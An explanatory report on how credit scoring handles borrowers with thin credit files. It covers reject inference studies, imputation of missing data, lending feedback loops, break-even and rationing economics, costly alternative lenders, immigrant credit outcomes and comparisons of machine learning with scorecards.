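A few lenders have approved applicants whom their own scores would have rejected, which lets researchers measure how much the missing outcomes matter.

The cleanest case involves a British lender that accepted virtually everyone who applied for one product during a period in 1997 and recorded whom it would normally have refused, which was about a third. In *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, Crook and Banasik (2002) trained one logistic scorecard on the normally accepted applicants and another on everybody. They counted an account as bad if the lender passed it to debt recovery within 12 months. On a sample of all applicants, the scorecards had AUCs of 0.782 and 0.784, so leaving out the outcomes of normally refused applicants had almost no effect on the ranking. Banasik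 and Crook later suggested that this was because the first scorecard already had plenty of bad borrowers to learn from, since nearly 30 percent of the normally accepted applicants went bad.

They then simulated stricter lenders by building an approval score from data on 2,540 Scottish applicants, ranking 9,668 English and Welsh applicants by that score, and training scorecards on only the top part of the ranking.

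| Share of applicants accepted | Loans used for training | AUC tested on accepted applicants | AUC tested on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest 20% | 1,289 | 0.865 | 0.782 |
| Safest 40% | 2,578 | 0.825 | 0.793 |
| Safest 60% | 3,867 | 0.818 | 0.801 |
| Safest 80% | 5,156 | 0.811 | 0.804 |
| Everyone | 6,446 | 0.805 | 0.805 |

The strictest lender loses about 0.023 of AUC compared with one that accepts everyone, and some of that loss must come simply from having a fifth as many loans. Testing the scorecard on its own borrowers, as lenders ordinarily have to, produces a much larger error. The lender gets an AUC of 0.865 and has no sign that the figure for all applicants is 0.782. Crook and Banasik call this difference "accept analysis delusion".

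Most of the lost accuracy came from errors in the level of predicted risk, not in the ranking of applicants. The strictest lender's scorecard classified 70.2 percent of all applicants correctly, against 73.7 percent for the one trained on all applicants. When the researchers kept its ranking but set the cut-off using the true default rate among all applicants, its accuracy rose to 72.6 percent. A scorecard trained on very safe borrowers predicts too few defaults, so a lender that uses its predictions without adjustment approves riskier applicants too easily.

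A Belgian mail-order company provides a second case. Its staff reviewed some credit orders by hand and approved 2,009 that the automatic score had rejected. Verstraeten and Van den Poel, in *The Impact of Sample Bias on Consumer Credit Scoring Performance and Profitability*, counted a customer as a defaulter once the company had sent a third payment reminder. By that measure, 5.3 percent of the orders approved by staff defaulted, compared with 1.7 percent of those the score had accepted. A new logistic model trained on score-accepted orders had an AUC 8 points lower on the staff-approved orders than on other score-accepted ones. Part of this gap may arise because the customers approved by staff were more alike in risk, which lowers AUC for any model.

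Giving the model the rescued orders helped only a little. With the same number of training orders, a mix that matched the applicant population raised AUC from 0.749 to 0.755 and profit by 0.4 percent. Also using the mix to choose the model's inputs increased the profit gain to 1 percent but eliminated the AUC gain. A model trained on a large enough sample of ordinary accepted orders ranked customers better than one trained on the smaller representative mix. The company accepted 87 percent of orders, so its score had excluded relatively few people. The staff also chose which orders to rescue and may have picked the better ones.

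The effects are larger in Kozodoi and colleagues' data from Monedo, a fintech company that made very small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have turned down. Of these, 66 percent fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of the borrowers it had accepted in the usual way. Monedo historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants, so if the random sample is typical, about 73 to 84 percent of the people it refused would have failed to repay. That would mean most refusals were correct by the company's standard, but 16 to 27 percent of the people refused would have repaid.

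Testing an XGBoost model only on accepted borrowers typically gave an AUC about 0.12 away from its true value. The model's AUC on the random sample was 0.798, and the best of several corrections for the missing outcomes raised it to 0.817. This suggests that training on accepted borrowers had lowered the model's AUC by at least 0.019.

Flexible models may suffer more from selective labels than scorecards do, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Kozodoi and colleagues found that their correction helped most when the model had many inputs, and Monedo's data had 2,409, while the British and Belgian scorecards had 46 and 31. But Monedo also had far riskier applicants and refused many more of them, which would make the problem worse for any model. None of the three studies reports separate results for thin files. Many of the refused applicants presumably had bad records rather than short ones,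 so the size of the effect for people with little history is unknown.

Without repayment outcomes for rejected applicants, a model's agreement with past rejections can easily be mistaken for evidence that they were correct. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scorecard for small Malaysian firms that its developers built on approved applicants and then applied to rejected ones. None of the rejected firms scored as low-risk. The paper presents this as evidence that the rejections reflected real credit risk, and the results as support for using the scorecard on firms with limited credit history. But nobody knows whether the rejected firms would have repaid. If the scorecard used the same warning signs as the original decisions, the two would agree whether or not those signs were reliable.

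### When the field is blank

Thin files also leave gaps in a model's input data. A person with no accounts has no "age of oldest account" or "share of limit used". The modeller has to decide how to handle these gaps, and that choice can greatly change an applicant's score.

The simplest way to handle incomplete records is to drop them. Sudjianto and Burakov removed 557 records that had no bureau information from the 10,000 in a FICO dataset on home-equity credit lines. That is a normal step in a methods paper, but a lender that did the same would train its model only on people with a credit file.

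Another option is imputation, which fills the gap with a guess, often the average or the median. If the median borrower's oldest account is eleven years old, a newcomer with no accounts is given an eleven-year history. Because the newcomer also has no missed payments, they look like someone who has paid on time for eleven years. *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2021) warns more generally that filling gaps with averages can make a minority group look more like the majority than it is.

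Modellers can add a flag for missing values or give blanks their own category in a scorecard. A missing record can then raise a borrower's predicted risk by itself. Suppose 800 of 10,000 past borrowers defaulted, including 28 (14 percent) of the 200 with a blank field. Borrowers with a blank then make up 3.5 percent of defaulters and 1.87 percent of repayers, so the weight of evidence for a blank is ln(0.035/0.0187), or about 0.63. Adding this to the log odds of an average borrower raises the predicted default rate from 8 to 14 percent.

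The 14 percent may be an accurate average, but a blank credit history can belong to a recent immigrant with savings, a teenager or a retired person who hasn't borrowed for years. The model gives them all the same penalty unless other inputs distinguish them.

Tree models usually don't need missing values to be filled in. At each split, XGBoost tries sending all the borrowers with missing values down each branch and keeps the choice that reduces the training error more. For example, a split might separate borrowers whose oldest account is under 24 months old, 12 percent of whom defaulted, from those with older accounts, 7 percent of whom defaulted. If 14 percent of the borrowers with no account age on record defaulted, they would be grouped with the borrowers who have newer accounts. But if the lender had approved such borrowers only when they had a guarantor, and 3 percent of them defaulted,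 they would be grouped with the borrowers who have older accounts. A new applicant with no record and no guarantor would then also be grouped at that split with borrowers who have long histories.

If the past loans contained no blanks, the branch a blank follows depends on a default setting in the software. Some packages send blanks down whichever branch holds more borrowers. Flagging blanks doesn't help here. In the LendingClub data, no one with a missing score got a loan, so a flag for missing scores would have the same value on every loan, and a model trained on those loans couldn't learn anything from it.

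Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, show that filling in missing values before training can produce an unfair model when some groups have more missing values than others. They propose decision trees that treat a missing value as information. In their experiments, which also added a fairness term to the training objective, these trees did better than existing fairness methods applied to filled-in data. This approach avoids inventing a credit history for anyone, but the model still learns what a missing value means from borrowers the lender approved.

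Scorecards have long had to handle missing values too, but their treatment of a blank is easier to see because it is one line in a table of weights. A boosted model can treat a blank differently depending on age, income or the type of loan, which could distinguish the immigrant from the retired person. But with only 200 blanks, each combination may cover a few dozen loans and a handful of defaults, so the estimates are again prone to small-sample error.

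### Refused applicants leave nothing to learn from

Lenders retrain their models as new loans mature. This improves predictions for most kinds of borrower, but not for people the lenders refuse, because refused applicants add no repayment records to the data.

This means that overestimates of a group's risk can persist, while new loans tend to correct underestimates. Suppose 8 percent of thin-file borrowers default and the lender should approve any group whose default rate is below 10 percent. If the lender has only 50 past loans to thin-file borrowers, there is about a one-in-five chance that six or more of them defaulted, which puts its estimate at 12 percent or higher. The lender then refuses the whole group. A year later it has thousands of new loans, but none to thin-file borrowers, so its estimate for them still rests on the same 50 loans. If only two of the 50 had defaulted, the lender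 would have kept lending to the group, seen more defaults and corrected its estimate. With 5,000 past loans to the group instead of 50, the chance of mistakenly refusing it would be close to zero.

According to *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), this kind of feedback loop exists only if the lender's decision affects which records enter the data for the next model. A lender can weaken the loop by buying bureau records that show how refused applicants handled other debts, much as Blattner and Nelson did in their research. It can also approve some people regardless of score, as a Nigerian phone-based lender did for half of the 46,937 applicants in a trial by Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, described in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022). Bureau records don't help with people whom every lender refuses, because those people have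 no other debts to look up.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of lending and retraining, and repeated the simulation 100 times. The model trained only on approved borrowers improved as loans accumulated, but it never performed as well as one trained on every applicant's outcome. The default rate among the applicants it would approve was on average 6 percentage points higher. The simulated market was harsh, with 70 percent of applicants being bad risks, and the gap between the models narrowed when the lender approved a larger share of applicants.

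There is less evidence of the loop in real lending. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) describes a micro-lending platform that approved 47 percent of applications from people who applied more than once and 34 percent from people who applied only once. The paper attributes this gap to repeat borrowers' good performance on earlier loans, which fits the idea that a first approval makes later ones easier. But people who are refused once may also be less likely to apply again, which would produce a similar gap.

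The loop comes from the lender's decisions, not the type of model, so scorecards have always had it. Stale data is a separate problem. It arises when the economy or the applicants change and old loans no longer resemble new ones, and it can affect long-established borrowers as much as newcomers. At the Belgian mail-order company, the existing score had been in use for six years and had an AUC of 0.713. A new model trained only on accepted orders reached 0.749, a gain almost six times as large as the one from adding the rescued orders. Some of that gain may come from better inputs rather than fresher data.

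A lender can fix stale data by retraining its model on recent loans if it still lends to the borrowers concerned. If it stopped lending to young firms or borrowers with little credit history during a recession, its latest evidence about them may be defaults from that recession, which can continue to affect the model's predictions long after the economy has recovered.

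## How does uncertainty become a higher rate, a smaller loan or a refusal?

Suppose the 23-year-old is a good borrower, with a true default risk of 2 percent. She and an equally reliable 45-year-old man with a thick file each ask for a one-year loan of $10,000, and both have clean records. In the earlier pool, where half the applicants are good borrowers, the lender estimates her default risk at 8.3 percent and his at 2.9 percent, and must base its offers on those estimates.

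### The break-even rate

A lender that makes many such loans covers its costs if the money it expects to get back equals what it paid for the funds. For each dollar lent for one year, this means

(1 − p)(1 + r) + p × R = 1 + c

where p is the predicted default rate, r the interest rate, R the share of the principal the lender recovers after a default, and c its funding cost. Solving for the interest rate gives

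r = (1 + c − p × R) ÷ (1 − p) − 1

If the lender's funds cost 5 percent and it recovers 40 percent of principal on a default, it breaks even at a rate of 6.9 percent for him and 10.9 percent for her. A lender that knew the true risk would charge both of them 6.3 percent. The lender's uncertainty therefore costs him about $60 over the year and her about $460.

Actual rates are higher because the formula leaves out staff, marketing and profit, and because some lenders also aim for a higher return on riskier loans.

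The formula uses the predicted default rate but not how sure the lender is of it. Ignoring uncertainty is reasonable for bad luck among individual borrowers, which averages out over many loans, but a mistaken prediction affects every loan in the group. Suppose the lender estimates an 8 percent default rate from its 50 past loans to thin-file borrowers and charges 10.7 percent. If the true default rate is 12 percent, it loses 2.8 cents on each dollar lent. If the true rate is 4 percent, it gains 2.8 cents, but a better-informed competitor could win those borrowers with a lower price, whereas the lender would be left with the loss-making loans. A cautious lender may therefore charge an extra margin to groups it knows little about, or lend to only a few borrowers in them.

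### Why lenders refuse instead of charging more

Lenders refuse many people a loan at any interest rate, though under the formula even a borrower with a 20 percent default risk could get one at 21.3 percent. In the classic explanation, *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) argued that a higher rate can change who borrows and what they do with the money, so that past some point raising the rate can reduce the lender's return.

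A higher rate can drive away good borrowers and leave the lender with a riskier group, which is called adverse selection. Of the 500 thin-file applicants with clean records, 325 are good borrowers and 175 are bad. If all of them accept a loan at 10 percent, the lender earns 4.2 percent after defaults, which is less than its 5 percent funding cost. It raises the rate to 10.9 percent, and 150 of the good borrowers turn down the loan. The bad borrowers all stay, because they care less about a rate they are less likely to pay. The default rate among the remaining 350 is 11 percent, and the lender's return falls to 3.1 percent. It would now need to charge 13 percent to break even, which would probably drive away more good borrowers.

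A higher interest rate can also lead borrowers to take more risk, a problem called moral hazard, even if none of them leave. Suppose a shop owner borrows $10,000 and can choose between a project sure to bring in $12,000 and a gamble with an even chance of bringing in $13,100 or nothing. If the gamble fails, the shop closes and she owes nothing further. At 6.9 percent interest, the safe project earns her $1,310 and the gamble an average of $1,205, so she chooses the safe project. At 10.9 percent, the figures are $910 and $1,005, so she chooses the gamble, and the lender has a 50 percent chance of not being repaid.

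Economists have disputed how general this result is. Stiglitz (1995), in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing in Markets with Adverse Selection*, acknowledges later work showing that rationing would disappear from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs could sell shares instead of borrowing. But selling shares is little help to most small firms. Only about 2 percent of the 6,525 US businesses with employees surveyed for the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* had received an equity investment in the past year, and the money often came from their owners.

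In *On the Possibility of Credit Rationing in the Stiglitz-Weiss Model*, Arnold and Riley (2009) raised a different objection, that the lender's return in the original model can't simply rise and then fall as the rate goes up, because it rises again at very high rates. Applicants refused at the low rate may then be able to borrow at a second, much higher one. The same happens with the 500 applicants, where a lender can break even on the bad borrowers at 21.3 percent once all the good ones have left. This version looks more like today's market, where many applicants turned down by a bank can still find an expensive lender.

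Lenders also refuse people because the law limits the interest they can charge. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that in August California's financial regulator settled with an unlicensed Texas company over 18 equipment loans that the regulator said exceeded the 10 percent limit in the state's constitution. Licensed finance lenders in California are exempt from that limit. With the funding cost and recovery rate used above, a lender bound by a 10 percent cap loses money on anyone whose predicted default rate is above 7.1 percent, so it could lend to the 45-year-old but not to the 23-year-old.

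A fixed cut-off for default risk has the same effect as an interest-rate cap that the lender chooses. If a lender refuses everyone with a predicted default rate above 6 percent, it never charges more than 9.1 percent interest. Lenders may accept the lost business because a single rule is easier to run, and because their predictions are least reliable for applicants just above the cut-off.

The cost of reviewing an application matters most for small loans. A $500 review adds about half a percentage point to the break-even rate on a $100,000 loan and more than 10 points on a $5,000 loan. If the lender approves only one applicant in three, the break-even rate rises further because the income from each loan has to cover three reviews. In the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, 37 percent of applicants wanted $50,000 or less.

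Review costs also help explain why the lender doesn't find out more about the 23-year-old. Proving that she is a good borrower would cut her rate from 10.9 to 6.3 percent, which is worth about $230 on a $5,000 loan and about $4,600 on a $100,000 loan. A $500 manual check makes sense only for the larger loan.

### Smaller, shorter and better secured loans

A lender can change a loan's terms instead of approving the request in full or refusing it. Of the firms in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey that applied for financing, 42 percent received everything they asked for, 36 percent received part of it and 22 percent received nothing. Some firms received less than they asked for because they declined an offer or were still waiting for one. Harbour and Freese (2026) report in *Small Business Loan Demand Increases* that banks in a Kansas City Fed survey, on balance, tightened all their small-business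 loan terms in the first quarter of 2026.

The lender's simplest protection is a lower limit. With 40 percent recovery, a default costs the lender $6,000 of principal on a $10,000 loan and $1,200 on a $2,000 loan. A small first loan also helps the lender tell good borrowers from bad ones. Suppose the lender makes a series of small loans to the 500 applicants and drops anyone who defaults. In each round, 2 percent of the good borrowers and 20 percent of the bad ones default. The expected default rate among those who remain falls from 8.3 percent to 7.5 percent after one repaid loan, and then to 6.8, 6.1 and 5.5 percent. A good borrower therefore has to repay four small loans before her expected default rate falls below the 6 percent cut-off.

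A shorter loan lets the lender find out sooner whether the borrower will repay and get its money back earlier, but it raises the monthly payments. Repaying $10,000 at 10.9 percent takes $883 a month over a year and $1,720 a month over six months. For a borrower with a tight budget, the shorter term may cause the missed payment that the lender was trying to avoid.

Collateral reduces the loss after a default, so the lender's prediction matters less. The table gives break-even rates for borrowers with different predicted default rates. The "Break-even rate" column assumes the 40 percent recovery used so far, the next assumes that collateral raises recovery to 80 percent, and the last adds the cost of a $500 review to an unsecured $5,000 loan.

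| Predicted default | Break-even rate | With 80% recovery | With a $500 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (known good borrower) | 6.3% | 5.5% | 16.5% |
| 2.9% (thick file, clean) | 6.9% | 5.7% | 17.2% |
| 8.3% (thin file, clean) | 10.9% | 7.3% | 21.8% |
| 20% (known bad borrower) | 21.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

Collateral shrinks the gap between the two clean records from 4 percentage points to about 1.5. Pledging a house or machinery can therefore make up for much of what is missing from a newcomer's file, but this option isn't open to equally reliable newcomers who own nothing to pledge.

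Among firms with debt in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, 51 percent had pledged business assets and 38 percent the owner's personal assets, up from 31 percent in 2019. In addition, 59 percent had given a personal guarantee, which is a promise by the owner to repay if the firm can't. With a guarantee, the shop owner borrowing at 10.9 percent interest would have to find $11,090 herself if the gamble failed. The gamble's average payoff would fall from a gain of $1,005 to a loss of about $4,540, so she would go back to the safe project. Guarantees therefore make lenders more willing to lend, but they also mean an owner can lose her home and savings if the business fails, even if she wasn't reckless.

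### When the only offer is an expensive one

People and firms that mainstream lenders turn down often borrow elsewhere. In the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, 49 percent of medium- and high-risk applicants tried an online lender, compared with 19 percent of low-risk ones. Applicants chose online lenders mainly for speed and the chance of getting funded. Of the firms that borrowed from an online lender, 60 percent said the cost was higher than they had expected, compared with 32 percent at large banks. The survey relies on what owners report and doesn't use a random sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

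One of the more expensive products is the merchant cash advance. The provider pays the firm a lump sum and takes a share of its card sales until it has collected a fixed total. Providers generally treat this as a purchase of future sales rather than a loan. They often require little credit history. LendingTree's *Best Merchant Cash Advances in October 2026* (2026) lists one with no minimum credit score. deBanked's *Seven Percent of Small Businesses Use MCAs on a Regular Basis* (2026) reports that 12 percent of the applicants in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey sought an advance, up from 9 percent a year earlier, and that providers turned down only 12 percent of those who sought one.

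Providers usually quote a "factor rate", a multiple of the amount advanced, which makes the price look low. In a Cleveland Fed presentation, *Findings from Research on Small Business Borrower Experiences*, Wiersch (2026) gives the example of a $50,000 advance repaid over six months at a factor rate of 1.15. With fees, the firm pays back $59,000. Because it repays steadily, it owes only about $25,000 on average. Paying $9,000 to borrow $25,000 for half a year is an annual rate of about 72 percent, close to Wiersch's estimate of 70. She found that two other products, advertised with a "4% fee rate" and "9% simple interest", cost roughly 45 percent a year. Her examples come from lenders' websites in a 2019 study, so they show how the pricing works but may not reflect today's prices.

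For comparison, Harbour and Freese report median rates of 6.7 percent fixed and 7.1 percent variable for new small-business term loans at urban banks in early 2026. These loans mostly went to different kinds of firm from those that take cash advances, so the gap doesn't measure how much more one firm would pay if it moved from a bank to a cash advance.

The gap is not all profit either. If the provider recovers 40 percent after a default and pays 5 percent a year for its funds, the $59,000 covers its losses as long as no more than about 21 percent of its customers default. At that default rate, nothing is left for sales commissions or staff. A provider whose customers are mostly bad borrowers might therefore make little money at these prices. On a good borrower with a 2 percent risk of default, it would expect to make about $7,600 before paying for commissions and staff.

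Better price data would show which case is more common. Small Business Majority, an advocacy group, cites an older study by the nonprofit lender Opportunity Fund that found some California firms paying an average of 94 percent a year and as much as 350 percent. That study covered only some of the state's firms, and national figures may not be available soon. The CFPB's May 2026 rule on small-business lending data leaves out merchant cash advances, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Retracts Prior Position* (2026).

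For individuals, the expensive alternative may be a payday loan. California's financial regulator, the DFPI, reports in its *Annual Report CDDTL 2024* (2025) that the average payday loan in 2024 was $252 at an annual rate of 364 percent, or about $35 over two weeks. A few dollars of processing cost greatly increase the annual rate on such a small, short loan. But the charges add up if the borrower keeps taking out loans, and 70 percent of the loans were repeat loans. Bakker and colleagues find that Americans with lower scores face higher interest rates and lower credit limits, and make more use of high-cost financial services.

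### Immigrants with good scores and short files

Most people with a short credit history are young or have borrowed little, so it's hard to separate the effect of the short history from everything else about them. Immigrants are a useful exception because they arrive as adults, often after years of borrowing, but US lenders generally can't see their foreign records.

In *Immigration and Credit in America*, Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins (2025) used TransUnion credit records up to 2024 to follow 6.1 million people born between 1975 and 1987. The government issued Social Security numbers in sequence until 2011, so a person's number shows roughly when they received it. The researchers classified the 344,261 people who got theirs between the ages of 21 and 29 as immigrants, and compared them with others born in the same year whose first recorded address was in the same ZIP code.

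At age 30, the immigrants' credit scores averaged 27 points higher than non-immigrants', and by 40 the gap was 33 points. An earlier draft by Cookson and colleagues put the gap at 20 to 35 points when immigrants first entered the credit system. Immigrants also repaid better than their scores implied. Among people with the same score at 30, immigrants were 1.4 percentage points less likely to fall 90 days behind on a debt by 37 than non-immigrants, whose average rate was 27 percent. Bakker and colleagues found the reverse for young Black borrowers.

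Immigrants had better scores than non-immigrants but got less credit for years. They became as likely to hold a credit card within about five years of arriving, but their card limits took up to a decade to catch up. By age 37, they were 13 percentage points less likely than non-immigrants ever to have had a car loan and 7 points less likely ever to have had a mortgage.

Immigrants differ from other Americans in many ways besides credit history, so Cookson and colleagues also compared groups of immigrants who were born in the same year but arrived one year apart, for instance at 21 and at 22. The later group had about 0.7 years less credit history, and two years after arrival its average card limit was $1,825 lower. But by the thirteenth year its average limit was $707 higher. Its members were still 0.9 percentage points less likely to have had a mortgage and 0.5 points less likely to have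 had a car loan.

The gap in card limits would be temporary if issuers start newcomers on small limits and raise them as payments come in. Because card issuers rely more on the credit file than mortgage or car lenders do, this gap is the strongest evidence that a short history itself matters. The lasting differences in mortgages and car loans after a one-year delay are small and have more possible explanations.

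Cookson and colleagues could rule out some of these explanations. The gaps remain among people still in the data in 2024, so immigrants leaving the country can't fully explain them. Lack of interest in credit doesn't explain the gaps in the early years either, since recent arrivals had more recent credit applications on file than non-immigrants of the same age. For cars, though, attitudes to borrowing probably play a part. In a national survey, immigrants were 15 percentage points less likely to say that borrowing to buy a car was all right. Cookson and colleagues attributed the car-loan gap to this aversion in a September 2025 draft, but in the December version they describe it only as a possible contributor.

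Each extra year in the country gives new arrivals a longer credit history, but also another year of American earnings, savings and career progress, all of which affect credit limits and mortgages. This is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, and the researchers say theirs is "not a causal design". Isolating the effect of credit history would require giving lenders the foreign records of some new arrivals and not others, then comparing the offers.

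### Who pays for the missing information?

If the 8.3 percent prediction is right for the group, the lender just breaks even by charging all 500 thin-file applicants 10.9 percent. On a $10,000 loan, each good borrower pays about $447 more than their own risk would justify, after allowing for their small chance of default, and each bad borrower pays about $829 less. The 325 overpayments and 175 underpayments cancel out, so the price is fair to the group as a whole, but it is unfair to the nearly two-thirds who overpay to subsidize the rest.

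It is hard to blame the lender for this if learning more about applicants would cost more than it saved. But if a few dollars' worth of extra data would identify most of the good borrowers, those borrowers pay more because the lender didn't buy it. If the lender charges 15 percent because the applicant has no other offer, the roughly 4 points above its costs reflect a lack of competition rather than risk or missing information.

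The group prediction can also be wrong. A lender that priced loans on credit scores alone would have charged the immigrants in Cookson and colleagues' data too much for their risk, and the young Black borrowers in Bakker and colleagues' data too little. A lender that knows only that a file is short can't tell whether the prediction overstates or understates the borrower's risk.

For good borrowers, a refusal is often worse than a high price. If the shop owner sticks to the safe project, she makes about $1,370 with a loan at 6.3 percent, $910 at 10.9 percent, and nothing if the lender refuses her. A rate cap or a strict cut-off protects some people from loans they can't repay. But when it excludes a good borrower, she loses the whole project instead of overpaying by a few hundred dollars, unless another lender offers her a rate that still leaves her a profit.

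## Does machine learning widen or narrow the gap compared with older scorecards?

The 23-year-old would pay 10.9 percent because her lender can't distinguish her from riskier people with similar files. A model that finds more patterns in those files might tell them apart better. To test this, researchers need to score the same applicants on the same data with both a scorecard and a machine-learning model. Comparing a fintech lender that uses machine learning with a bank that doesn't is much less informative, because the two probably also differ in their customers, data and the risks they accept.

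The answer also depends on which gap researchers measure. Two groups can differ in their approval rates, their interest rates, and how accurately a model ranks their members. A new model can narrow one of these gaps and widen another.

### How a better model can raise a group's predicted risk

Suppose two groups of 1,000 borrowers differ only in how many credit accounts they have. People with very few or very many accounts default 6 percent of the time, and everyone else defaults 2 percent of the time. In the first group, 100 people have very few accounts, 800 have a moderate number and 100 have very many. In the second group, the numbers are 400, 200 and 400.

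A scorecard that fits a straight line to the number of accounts shows no trend, because risk is equally high at both ends, so it predicts the overall average of 4 percent for everybody. A tree-based model fits the curve and predicts 6 percent at the ends and 2 percent in the middle. The average prediction across all 2,000 people is still 4 percent, but it falls to 2.8 percent for the first group and rises to 5.2 percent for the second. Both new averages are correct, which means the second group had benefited because the scorecard underestimated its risk.

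The effect on approvals depends on the cut-off. At 3 percent, the scorecard approves nobody, while the tree-based model approves 800 people in the first group and 200 in the second. Both groups gain approvals, but their approval rates now differ by 60 percentage points. At 5 percent, the scorecard approves everybody and the tree-based model approves the same 800 and 200, so both groups lose approvals.

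A scorecard that sorted the number of accounts into categories would also capture this curve. It would still miss patterns that depend on several inputs at once, unless the modeller had built them in.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) calls this effect flexibility and distinguishes it from triangulation, in which a model indirectly detects which group a borrower belongs to. Suppose instead that the first group defaults 3 percent of the time and the second 5 percent, however many accounts they have, and that the lender may not use group membership. The straight line again gives 4 percent for everybody. But four in five people with very few or very many accounts belong to the second group, so the tree-based model predicts 4.6 percent for them and 3.4 percent for everyone else. It therefore overstates the risk of a member of the first group who has few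 accounts, whose true risk is 3 percent.

### Approvals and interest rates on US mortgages

Fuster and colleagues looked for both effects in 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They linked federal records of borrowers' race and income to a database showing who fell at least 90 days behind on payments within three years. To represent the older technology, they used a logistic regression that grouped income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value into bins, much as a scorecard does. To represent the newer technology, they used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They gave both models the same information, which did not include race.

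On loans set aside for testing, the random forest raised AUC from 0.857 to 0.863. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than White and Asian borrowers to benefit from lower predicted risk. The researchers then simulated a competitive market in which lenders charge each applicant the break-even rate and refuse anyone for whom no such rate exists.

Approval rates rose for every racial group. They rose most for Black applicants, from 77.7 to 79.3 percent, compared with a rise from 90.3 to 91.1 percent for White non-Hispanic applicants, so the approval gap narrowed by 0.8 percentage points. But the interest rate gap widened, with the average rate for Black borrowers going from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points above the White average. On a $200,000 mortgage, the extra 0.045 points come to about $90 a year. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers concluded that machine learning helps disadvantaged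 groups get a mortgage, while the unequal effects appear in interest rates.

Some of the wider price gap comes from riskier people entering the market. In the simulation, borrowers only one model accepted paid roughly 0.7 to 1 percentage point more than average. But the gap also widened among people both models accepted. In that group, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid about 0.06 percentage points more than White and Asian borrowers under the logistic model and about 0.09 points more under the random forest.

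Rates also varied more within each group. Their standard deviation rose from 0.37 to 0.46 points for Black borrowers and from 0.30 to 0.36 for White borrowers. Many Black borrowers would therefore probably have paid less, despite the group's higher average.

To measure how much triangulation mattered, Fuster and colleagues compared the benefit of adding race as an input with the benefit of switching to the random forest. Race accounted for roughly 6 to 10 percent of the combined gain in AUC, depending on which change was made first. Race and its interactions with other inputs accounted for as much as 31 percent of the gain in precision. The random forest was also slightly better at predicting from the other inputs whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic, with an AUC of 0.753 against 0.749. Fuster and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mostly from flexibility. However, their breakdown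 covers only the gain in accuracy, and the wider gap in interest rates could have a different mix of causes.

The study is now mainly of historical interest for understanding how models treat borrowers with little credit history. Its borrowers had all obtained mortgages, and the models included their credit history only as a FICO score, so the random forest couldn't find patterns in the underlying credit files. The study also reports results by race, not by length of credit history.

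### FinRegLab's comparison on bureau and bank data

In a FinRegLab study, Zhao and Cochran linked detailed credit bureau records to bank-account data for 424,546 people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. They built logistic regressions and XGBoost models on each kind of data and on both together, then tested them on 107,789 people whose records they had not used to build the models.

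They also simulated lenders that approve everyone whose predicted default rate is below a cut-off, using 3, 5 and 7 percent to represent prime, near-prime and subprime lenders. They weighted the results to match the credit scores of people opening new accounts nationally.

| Model and data | AUC | Approved at 3% | Approved at 5% | Approved at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, bureau | 0.8653 | 65.18% | 74.88% | 81.01% |
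| XGBoost, bureau | 0.8831 | 67.66% | 76.00% | 81.18% |
| Logistic regression, bureau and cash flow | 0.8682 | 65.71% | 75.20% | 81.32% |
| XGBoost, bureau and cash flow | 0.8854 | 68.21% | 76.49% | 81.65% |

On bureau data, boosted trees raised AUC by 0.0178 and increased approvals by 2.5 points at the 3 percent cut-off, 1.1 points at 5 percent and 0.2 points at 7 percent. The shrinking gain fits the earlier example, in which spreading out the predictions adds approvals at a strict cut-off and removes them at a lenient one. At 7 percent, the main benefit was fewer bad loans. The logistic model approved 31.8 percent of the people who later defaulted, and XGBoost approved 27.2 percent.

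The changes differed considerably between groups. The next table compares the two models that used only bureau data. In the table, a serious problem means a payment at least 60 days late or a worse event, such as a foreclosure, and lower income means up to $51,000 a year coming into the person's accounts.

| Group | Logistic, 3% cut-off | XGBoost, 3% cut-off | Logistic, 7% cut-off | XGBoost, 7% cut-off |
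|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent serious problem | 8.5% | 13.1% | 31.7% | 34.9% |
| Older serious problem | 48.2% | 54.6% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| No serious problem | 90.8% | 90.7% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| Lower income | 40.3% | 43.0% | 62.3% | 61.4% |
| Higher income | 69.9% | 72.3% | 84.5% | 84.9% |
| Black or Hispanic | 56.7% | 60.2% | 76.4% | 76.3% |
| White | 69.0% | 71.5% | 83.8% | 84.0% |

The approval gap between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants narrowed by about a point at the strict 3 percent cut-off and widened by about a third of a point at the lenient 7 percent cut-off. The income gap narrowed by 0.2 points at the strict cut-off and widened by 1.3 at the lenient one. These changes are small, and some may be sampling error, but they suggest that the same model could narrow the gap at a prime lender and widen it at a subprime lender.

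The gains at the strict cut-off went to people with serious problems in their files. Approvals hardly changed for people without such problems, although the model got better at predicting which of them would default. The 23-year-old has never missed a payment, so she would belong to the group without serious problems. Most people in that group presumably have much longer files than she does, so the group's results are a poor guide to her chances.

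XGBoost also narrowed the racial gap in accuracy. AUC rose from 0.846 to 0.871 for Black and Hispanic borrowers and from 0.870 to 0.885 for White borrowers. For lower-income borrowers, AUC rose from 0.818 to 0.843, a somewhat larger gain than for higher-income borrowers.

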